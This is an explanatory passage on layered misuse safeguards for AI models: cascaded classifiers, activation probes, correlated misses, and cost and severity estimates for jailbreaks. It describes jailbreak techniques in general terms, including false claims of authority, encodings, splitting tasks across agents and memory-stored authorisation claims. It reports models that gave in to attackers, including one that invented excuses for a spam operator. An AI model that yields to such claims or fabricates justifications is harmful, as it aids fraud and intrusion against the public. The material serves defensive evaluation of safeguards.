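A filter can be useful without being perfect if it makes misuse slow, costly or unreliable. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume full detail for 60% of the steps and half detail for the rest:

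Chance of success per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a project with ten steps, the filter would lower the chance of completing all of them from about 60% (0.95^10) to about 7% (0.77^10). With fifty steps, the chance would fall from about 8% to roughly 0.0002%. A tax question has one step, so the customer's chance of success would fall only from 95% to 77%. These numbers are only illustrations, because real steps depend on one another and people can notice a mistake and ask again.

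The harm from each success matters too. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected loss per use when some users are attackers:

Expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attack succeeds and λ is the smallest loss from a success. Suppose one question in 1,000 at the bank is an attempt to get tax advice, one attempt in five succeeds, and each success costs the bank at least £50. The expected loss is at least 1p per question, which the bank may well accept. With the same filter and the same share of attackers, the expected loss from a biology model could be intolerable because λ is so much larger. A low average error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't change this, because attackers choose the inputs on which the filter fails.

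Attackers also learn, so σ can rise after launch. An article by NIST, the US standards institute, describes a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every prompt from an attacker who adapts to it. NIST concludes that organisations should keep monitoring and updating their safeguards. The proof covers only fixed guardrails, so it doesn't show that a developer who keeps repairing a filter must always fall behind.

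*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate conditions that a system must meet. It proves that designers can divide the problem along these lines and combine the solutions soundly. The bank can therefore reason about its assistant and filter separately, but it still needs a filter that can recognise tax advice.

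Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule based on meaning state which errors it tolerates, how often, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. The bank can't verify that its assistant will never give tax advice. It could instead require that the assistant give such advice in response to no more than one in 100 ordinary tax questions, and that a tester who sees each verdict need at least two hours to get any.

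## Arranging classifiers in stages

A filter that recognises tax advice well enough to meet such a target may need too much compute to run on every message. Anthropic's exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, and guards that reason through a written policy are slow as well as compute-intensive. But most of the bank's customers ask about cards and balances, and a much simpler program can identify those messages as unrelated to tax.

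A cascade takes advantage of this. A cheap classifier reads everything and escalates whatever looks suspicious. A costlier classifier then reads only the escalated messages and decides whether to block them. If the first classifier costs c₁ per message, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the messages:

Cost per message = c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per message and escalates 5% of messages to a second classifier that uses 20 units. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per message, a tenth of what running the second classifier on every message would use.

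### Why the first stage must not miss

If the first stage wrongly escalates a question about opening hours, the second classifier can clear it, and the customer notices a short delay at most. If the first stage lets a tax question through, the second classifier never sees it. A cascade therefore can't catch more than its first stage does:

Recall of the cascade = recall of the first stage × recall of the second stage on what it receives

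Suppose the bank receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 ask for tax advice. Of the messages that reach the second classifier, it catches 95% of the tax questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The bank can set the first classifier's threshold low or high.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage recall | 99% | 80% |
| First-stage false-positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Messages escalated | 10,890 | 1,790 |
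| Tax questions blocked | about 940 | 760 |
| Permitted messages blocked | about 200 | about 20 |

With the high threshold, the bank pays for far fewer second checks, but 190 more tax questions never reach the second classifier, so improving that classifier would not catch them. With the low threshold, the first stage wrongly flags one permitted message in ten. That would be unacceptable if the first stage blocked messages itself, but after the second check the bank blocks only 0.2% of permitted messages.

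The 2% is probably optimistic, because the permitted messages that reach the second classifier are the ones that most resemble tax questions. The bank should therefore measure that classifier's error rates on escalated messages instead of ordinary traffic.

First-stage misses are also hard to find after launch. With the low threshold, only 10 of the 89,110 messages that the first stage lets through are tax questions, so if the bank sent a random 1% of those messages to the second classifier, the sample would usually contain no tax questions. The bank would learn more by running the first stage alone on the reworded, translated and encoded questions from the earlier tests.

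Anthropic set the threshold of its first cascade in a similar way, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes. Both stages were language models, and the first cost about a third as much to run as the second. The researchers chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second classifier costs 1 per exchange:

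1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, so making it more efficient would save much more compute than making the second stage more efficient. The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the cascade, but a more efficient second classifier alone accounted for a factor of three. Paid attackers caused serious failures at about the same rate in both systems, 0.9 per 100,000 queries. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

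### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for a model that could browse the web and use software. The first stage, a fast topic classifier, originally checked only whether user messages, tool calls and final answers related to biology. If they did, a reasoning model sorted the content into threat categories and determined whether the user could see it. The categories separated help with weapons from risky dual-use laboratory work and from general scientific explanations. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar two-stage monitor for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

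In this design, the first classifier uses less compute and has the easier task. It escalates requests from both vaccine developers and attackers, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. At the bank, it would escalate both the question about the tax statement and the one about the home office, and the second stage would apply the written rule.

OpenAI chose a threshold at which the topic classifier caught at least 95% of biology content. The table gives the classifier's results alongside those published a year later in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

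| Date | What OpenAI tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Topic classifier, separating biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| July 2025 | Reasoning monitor, on difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| July 2026 | Whole system, on difficult biology examples | 94.8% | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Whole system, on difficult cybersecurity examples | 80.6% | Not reported |

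The table can't be used to measure how much the system improved in biology, because the 2025 and 2026 tests used different examples. The 2025 test of the reasoning monitor included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. In the 2026 test, the system missed about one in 20 difficult examples in biology but one in five in cybersecurity.

The topic classifier's 96% also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI measured it on text representative of ordinary traffic, and most people who ask about biology have no reason to hide it. If an attacker rewords, translates or encodes a request so that it no longer looks like biology, the first-stage topic classifier may let it through. The request then never reaches the reasoning model, which might have detected the disguise.

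OpenAI reduced this risk with GPT-5.6 by adding probes to the first stage for the two larger models in the family. The system now escalates content if any first-stage classifier flags it. This produces more false alarms, which are acceptable at a first stage, but a probe may catch a disguised request that gets past a classifier reading only the text.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also trained probes to detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If a probe triggers, the system pauses the answer while a separate check evaluates it, then blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-6 Astra.

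### How Anthropic trains its probe

In Anthropic's production system, the entire first stage is a probe that checks for misuse directly, so it doesn't have to escalate every biology student's question. This matters on a service that many scientists use. But misuse is harder to recognise than a subject, and the probe is only a linear formula. The training method in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is designed to make that formula as accurate as possible.

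**Scoring each token** comes first. Like any linear probe, this one computes a score from the activations ψ_t, which σ then turns into a probability:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

A score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean harm is more likely. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model. In testing, about 1.4% of attacks got past it, and versions that used fewer layers did worse.

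A probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

**Averaging over a window** stops one odd token from blocking an answer. The training method averages the scores of the latest M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

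Anthropic averaged scores over a window of 16 tokens. If a window of four tokens had scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the 5 alone would mean a 99% probability of harm, but the average of −1 means 27%. A harmful passage should keep the scores high for many tokens, so it will still raise the average. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

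**Weighting the loss** deals with a mismatch between the labels and the task. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two of the bank's answers start "Your annual statement is under Documents," but only the second goes on to explain what the customer can deduct. The opening is harmless in both, but the second answer's label marks it as harmful, so ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm there towards 50%.

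Anthropic therefore gives most weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

Loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

The first sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. BCE is the same penalty for wrong predictions as in the streaming output classifier, and y is the exchange's label. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A very large τ would make the weights equal, while a very small one would put nearly all the weight on the highest score.

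Suppose an exchange has just three averaged scores, −4, −4 and 2. With τ = 1, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. The effect depends on the label:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.7 | 2.1 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low score for the opening and high score for the ending are correct, and the weighting almost removes the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that might have blocked the answer, and the weighting triples the penalty.

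The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had not used in training. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. The probe almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. This makes it better suited to escalating exchanges than to blocking them.

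### The production system

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, also built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The final score therefore depends on both stages, not just the second. If the probe gives 1.5 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is about −0.5, so a strongly negative score from the classifier can still clear an exchange that the probe scored as mildly suspicious.

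Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and more than 99% of those passed. The system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The next table compares this system with the earlier cascade, which used a small language model as its first stage. The table sets the compute used by the original pair of input and output classifiers at 100.

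| | Language model first | Probe first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic escalated | about 10% | 5.5% |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Relative computing cost | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Queries from attackers | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious failures | 5 | 1 |
| Serious failures per 100,000 queries | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The large saving in compute is easy to explain, since the first stage had used most of the compute. The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the earlier cascade's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 serious failures on average, so seeing only one could easily be luck. Still, the attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

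If the bank can't use a probe, it can put a topic classifier in front of a policy-following guard, since both need only the text. If the bank receives only a few thousand messages a day, it may be simpler to run the better classifier on all of them, which also removes the risk that the first stage misses a message it should have flagged.

### When layers miss the same messages

In a cascade, both stages have to flag a message before the system blocks it. Other safeguards run in parallel, so any one of them can stop a forbidden answer. The assistant's own refusals and a separate filter work this way, as do the several classifiers in OpenAI's first stage. Multiplying the miss rates of such layers gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent.

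Suppose the bank has two filters, each of which misses 10% of tax questions, and it blocks a message if either filter flags it. Out of 1,000 tax questions, the first filter misses 100. If the errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of those:

Independent misses: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, or 10 questions

If both filters miss exactly the same questions, the second adds nothing:

Fully correlated misses: 10%, or 100 questions

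The true figure usually lies between the two. To find it, the bank can run the second filter on only the questions that the first filter misses. If the second misses 40 of the 100, the two filters together miss 4%. The bank could not have worked this out from the second filter's average miss rate of 10%.

Classifiers tend to miss the same messages when they rely on the same signs. If both of the bank's filters were trained on examples full of the word "deduct", a question about a spare room that doesn't use the word may get past both. This overlap matters more against attackers, who keep trying messages until one gets past every layer.

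Anthropic's researchers looked for this overlap by ranking attack exchanges by each classifier's score and comparing the rankings. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the rankings of two separate language-model classifiers agreed with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This is probably because the probe takes the guarded model's activations as input, while the others take text. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, so the reported gains are somewhat overstated. The probe's and the Haiku 4.5 classifier's rankings still agreed to some extent, so combining them gives less protection than combining two fully independent classifiers would.

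OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 suggest a much larger overlap between its checks on prompts and on answers. OpenAI reports recall for each check and for the system overall. It doesn't define the overall figure, but this is higher than either of the others, so it presumably counts an example as caught if either check flags it. If all three figures come from the same examples, the misses compare as follows:

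| | Missed by the prompt check | Missed by the answer check | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In cybersecurity, the prompt check adds almost nothing to the answer check, which is unsurprising because the same reasoning model applies the same policy to both.

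OpenAI tries to reduce such overlaps by training the guarded model's refusals separately from the classifiers. The results with GPT-5.5 were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that experts got the model itself to give forbidden biology answers, but the reasoning monitor identified the most serious of these jailbreaks. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop and worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking the final version.

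### What happens after a flag

After the last stage of a cascade classifies a message, the operator has to decide how to respond. Refusing is the simplest response and the right one for the bank, whose assistant can suggest a tax adviser. The refusal has to cover everything the user can see. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users might briefly see forbidden biology content in a summary of the model's reasoning before the system blocked the final answer.

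**Switching to a weaker model** lets the user keep working. OpenAI sent some high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to a less capable model, based on signs of suspicious use. It dropped this a month later with GPT-5.4 Thinking and began blocking individual messages for some customers instead. With GPT-5.6, it let users of its chat and coding products retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Anthropic's re-routing from Fable 5 follows the same logic. Switching models makes sense when the danger comes from the model's ability. It would not help the bank, because a weaker model can also give tax advice, and that advice is more likely to be wrong.

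**Human review** is practical only for a small number of cases. If Anthropic's system handled a million exchanges a day, the probe would escalate 55,000 of them, far too many for people to read, though they could manage the 500 refusals. OpenAI instead reviews accounts whose flags reach a set level, first by machine and in some cases by hand. It may then watch them more closely, restrict them or ban them.

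OpenAI tested this process in 2025 by sending it two days of traffic from its own testers. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test shows that the process can catch persistent attackers. It included no honest scientists, so it didn't measure how many of them would also lose their accounts.

Applying stricter safeguards to an account is less drastic than banning it. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitors more context. The company expected the model's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

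A business that builds on someone else's model also has to consider how its supplier will respond to misuse. If one of the bank's customers keeps asking the assistant for malware, the supplier may restrict the bank's account. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, so that it can act against that user instead of the whole business.

**Verified access** establishes who is asking, which a classifier can't determine from the text. OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals includes an access level, Daybreak Blue, that relaxes some safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on several kinds of security work with and without it. With Daybreak Blue, the completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for writing code to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission to test their own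 defences. On a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, many outside the programme's purpose, the model fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

The standard safeguards block a lot of legitimate work, as the low rates without verification show. But verified access makes a stolen account far more valuable to an attacker, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. Vetting can't replace the classifiers, because a verified user may still ask for something outside the agreed work. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring these users and blocks the most dangerous requests for everyone.

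## Estimating how much protection remains

Suppose the bank tests its filters with 50 kinds of disguise, using 20 tax questions for each. The filters catch every question in 49 of these disguises and none in the fiftieth, so they score 98%. But a customer who discovers the fiftieth disguise can get an answer to any tax question.

A pass rate on a fixed test weights every disguise equally, but an attacker drops the ones that fail and keeps the one that works, so the rate can overstate protection. Retraining can make this worse. If the bank trains its filters on the questions they missed, the score will rise, but a disguise that wasn't in the test may work as well as before.

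Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If the filters miss 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63%, and someone who adapts should do better. Cisco's researchers attacked 15 leading models from five companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase. Either way, the researchers are right that a single-prompt score is a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker can do.

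### Measures that allow for adaptation

Four other measures come closer to what a determined attacker would experience.

| Measure | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | How often an attack succeeds | Automated attempts make the rate look lower |
| Hours to first failure | How long a skilled person has to work | Often leaves out people who never succeeded |
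| Cost to find a universal jailbreak | How much money an attacker needs | Depends on the attacker's tools |
| Harm enabled | What an attacker can do that was impossible before | Hard to measure, and changes as other tools improve |

The choice of measure matters because a filter's failure rate per attempt depends partly on how attackers work. In Anthropic's tests of its production system, attackers sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is one every 32 seconds, so a large share of the queries were probably automated or minor edits. Sending 100 trivial variations instead of one careful prompt lowers the filter's failure rate per attempt without making the filter any stronger.

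Hours are harder to inflate, but there are two ways to count them. The person who caused the system's only serious failure took 30 hours, while dividing everyone's time by the number of failures gives 1,736 hours per failure. At that rate, 58 people attacking the system for 30 hours each would cause about one serious failure between them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems tested. That comparison favours systems with few failures, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the typical time is the same.

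An average can also hide quick successes. Suppose the bank's testers work for 60 hours in total and get tax advice four times, or once every 15 hours. If successes come at a steady rate, the chance that a tester succeeds within the first two hours is:

1 − e^(−2/15) ≈ 12%

The bank therefore can't promise that getting tax advice takes at least two hours. It could instead require that no more than one tester in five succeed within that time.

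### What thirteen failures and one failure can prove

Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and its later production system had one in 198,000. The later rate is roughly a quarter of the earlier one, but with so few failures, luck could account for much of the difference.

The Poisson distribution describes how the number of rare events varies by chance when they happen independently and at a steady rate. If the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is:

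P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

An exact 95% interval contains the values of μ that are reasonably compatible with the count. At its lower end, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as the testers did is only 2.5%. At its upper end, the chance of seeing no more than they did is 2.5%. For a single failure:

Lower end: 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025

Upper end: e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

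Dividing both by 198 gives the range per thousand queries, about 0.0001 to 0.028. The same method gives these intervals for Anthropic's four systems:

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
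| Cascade with a language model first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system with a probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. The production system could be far stronger than the oldest one, or slightly weaker.

Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so it's worth comparing the two systems directly. Together they had 14 serious failures, and the production system received 22% of the queries. If both were equally strong, each failure would have a 22% chance of falling on the production system. The probability that it had at most one of the 14 is:

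0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 15%

A result this good would therefore happen about one time in seven even without any improvement, so the counts alone aren't enough to tell which system is stronger. If the production system had kept the same failure rate over a million queries, with five failures, that probability would have been below 1%.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the attempts are not independent. An attacker edits one prompt many times and, after finding a weakness, can exploit it again with small changes. Suppose the 13 failures came from only five different ideas. If we treat each idea as one independent event that accounts for 2.6 failures, the interval for the oldest system widens from 0.010–0.032 to roughly 0.006–0.044.

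Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards before it tested the first cascade, so conditions differed between tests. Intervals calculated from the counts do not reflect this change, the differences between the guarded models, or the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found.

Anthropic's comparison of several classifiers on the same 7,000 or so attack exchanges is better evidence for the production system, because neither the attackers' luck nor their skill could favour one classifier over another. But the exchanges were fixed, so the comparison can't show how attackers would have adapted to each classifier.

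### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four companies' leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team started with 67 building blocks, including role-play, false claims of authority and encodings, most of which came from published research, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

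Running every attack on every harmful request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. In each of five subjects, an attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tried the remaining attacks on the full set of 72, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of these in at least one subject. Anthropic's strictest count required answers to all eight questions, so the two organisations' universal jailbreaks are not directly comparable.

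| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expert steering helped even more than the raw counts suggest, because the expert built only half as many attacks. The share of attacks that were universal rose from 6% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert would need only one or two tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks mostly succeeded in the same subjects as the random ones, so a random search, which takes little effort, can at least show a developer which subjects a weak model protects least.

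A newer model isn't always better protected. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, although the expert's attacks no longer produced any in biology.

**How the costs work** affects how much weight they can bear. The averages of $58 and $278 are simply what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, that means about $3,650 for 63. A real attacker needs only one and would stop there, so Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate:

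Cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tries each attack on 8 requests and tests only the promising ones on all 103. Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, one attack in ten goes on to the full test, and one in 50 is universal. Each attack then takes 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average, and finding a universal one costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.02 = $17.50. If most successful attacks are variations on one idea, the correction raises this figure, because an attacker who lacked that idea would have to search longer.

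By the second method, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four subjects where the random search found universal jailbreaks, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, where the second method gives $206. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so it is more reliable than any single cost estimate.

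**Finding no universal jailbreak** in a test doesn't mean that few exist. If 1,000 random attacks include none, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 possible attacks are universal jailbreaks, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. But if there are 100 million possible attacks, there could still be as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. An attacker with a good idea of where to look might find one quickly, even though random attempts would rarely succeed.

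The automatic grader probably hid some successes. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%:

0.98 × 0.764 + 0.02 × 0.023 ≈ 0.75

In biology, the grader missed 33% of successes, so an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67%. This assumes the misses are spread evenly, which can't be quite right, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached 75% in biology. Still, the absence of any attack that reached 75% in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the grader missed so many successes.

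Timm and colleagues state several other limits. They tested only prepared attacks, not methods that keep changing a prompt in response to the target. That is a large omission, because Zhu and colleagues found an automated search of this kind highly effective against Anthropic's classifier. Timm and colleagues also tested only chat, not agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Their prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

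The ranking also doesn't penalise false alarms, because it counts only harmful requests. Fable 5 still had its very broad launch filter for biology when FAR.AI tested it in mid-July, so it was also blocking many harmless questions when it got its clean result in biology. Because the test covers each company's whole product, it can't show how much of the protection came from a classifier.

FAR.AI presents its results as a minimum standard. A model that fails can be broken by methods that other companies already block. Passing does not rule out weakness to methods the test left out.

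The bank could copy the approach on a small scale by combining its own paraphrases, translations and encodings at random, trying each combination on 8 tax questions, and testing the promising ones on many more. If none of 200 combinations proved to be a universal jailbreak, up to about 1.5% of such combinations might still work. The bank should also run the same combinations on permitted questions.

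### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A failure rate counts all serious failures equally, and a price doesn't measure what the attacker gets for the money. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the June 2026 withdrawal addresses this for cybersecurity. It rates each jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) by adding up scores on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
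|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds it up | Existing tools can already do the same, or an expert has to pick out the few useful outputs |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work of turning the technique into an attack | The attacker needs time and skill with language models |
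| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated level 0, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise, the total sets the minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they can't lower it.

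Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have rated highly, assuming no other tool could find it, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the technique that led to the June withdrawal would probably score close to 0 for capability gain, since several other models found the same vulnerabilities.

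This makes the scale more informative than a label such as "universal", but also harder to apply. Scoring capability gain requires testing rival models and tools, and the result can go out of date within months. Discoverability can change suddenly if a secret technique leaks. Because the scores are added, a modest technique that anyone can use may get the same total as a powerful one that few could find. Reviewers can raise a level, which helps with this problem but depends on their judgement.

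Seriousness is meant to rise exponentially with level, so averaging the levels would be a mistake. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, a level-4 jailbreak is as serious as 5^3 = 125 level-1 jailbreaks. A filter with a single level-4 jailbreak would then have a larger problem than a filter with ten level-1 jailbreaks.

The bank would need a different first axis. Tax advice is available in any library, so jailbreaking the bank's assistant gives the customer almost no new capability. The harm comes from the bank's responsibility for a wrong answer, and the bank could score that harm by the likely cost of a complaint or claim. Breadth still matters, because a method that works for every tax question could spread among customers.

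### What attackers do when they are not in a test

Paid testers have a set list of questions and a reward for getting past the filter, whereas criminals only want to finish their work. Judging by records of their activity, criminals often seem to need much less ingenuity than testers do.

Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, collected logs that attackers had left on machines running AI coding tools. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports that none of the logs contained sophisticated encodings or tricks. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers varied widely in skill and mostly used closed models, whose developers can add filters.

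The operator of a bulk-email scheme asked a model whether the project was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the emails close to phishing. When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, the model dropped its objection and made up an explanation for the evidence against him. Another attacker, who was building a chatbot to defraud people, saved a claim of authorisation in the model's long-term memory so that it applied to every later session.

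Some attackers also split up their tasks. The operators of a hacking framework called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. Decomposition exploits the same weakness in laboratory tests.

In several conversations the models asked for written proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. But the same user got help with other attacks by saying he owned the site. Talos concludes that guardrails provided little protection. That seems right for the attacks that went ahead, but its own examples show that refusals sometimes held.

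The logs can't provide a failure rate. They come from attackers careless enough to leave them exposed, so more skilful attackers may be missing. People who gave up after a refusal may also have left less behind for Talos to find. The logs also record how whole products behaved, not whether a separate classifier was running or what it missed.

Ciphers and rare languages still matter. Attackers had little reason to try them when simply claiming to have permission was enough. If developers block that approach, some attackers will probably turn to the methods that succeed in laboratory tests.

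Claiming permission shouldn't get a message past a rule based purely on subject, like the bank's. If the customer writes that she is a qualified accountant and that the branch manager has approved her question, the question is still about tax. The bank should still include such claims in its test, because a policy-following guard might make an exception for them. The bank can state in its written policy that no claim in a message changes the rule.

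The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, played the attacker itself. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that investigators ran in the spring. All four produced feasible attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two plans concerned explosives and two concerned the electrical grid.

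The safeguards refused requests, removed information and suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The platforms combined existing information within hours, which GAO says might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, which found no universal jailbreak for two companies' models or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GAO needed only one plan from each platform, not a method that worked on 75% of requests, and its investigators could adapt for hours. GAO also tested a physical attack on the grid, which falls outside all five of FAR.AI's subjects. A filter that withstands a search for universal jailbreaks can therefore still fail against a patient person with a single goal.

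GAO describes one plan per platform, on different subjects, and doesn't offer a ranking or a success rate. It had no comparison group that tried to make the same plans without AI, so the saving of weeks or months is estimated rather than measured.

### When the attacker can use another model

An attacker who meets a strong filter can switch to a model without one. In one case Biasini describes, a Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the Telegram messaging service. The attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model that resisted, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one instance, its agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

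A filter protects the public most when its model can do something that no other available model can. Suppose an attacker would have a 60% chance of completing a project with an unfiltered version of the strongest model, and a 50% chance with a less well-guarded rival model. Even a perfect filter on the strongest model would lower the attacker's chance only to 50%. If the rival offered just a 10% chance, the same filter would prevent most of the harm.

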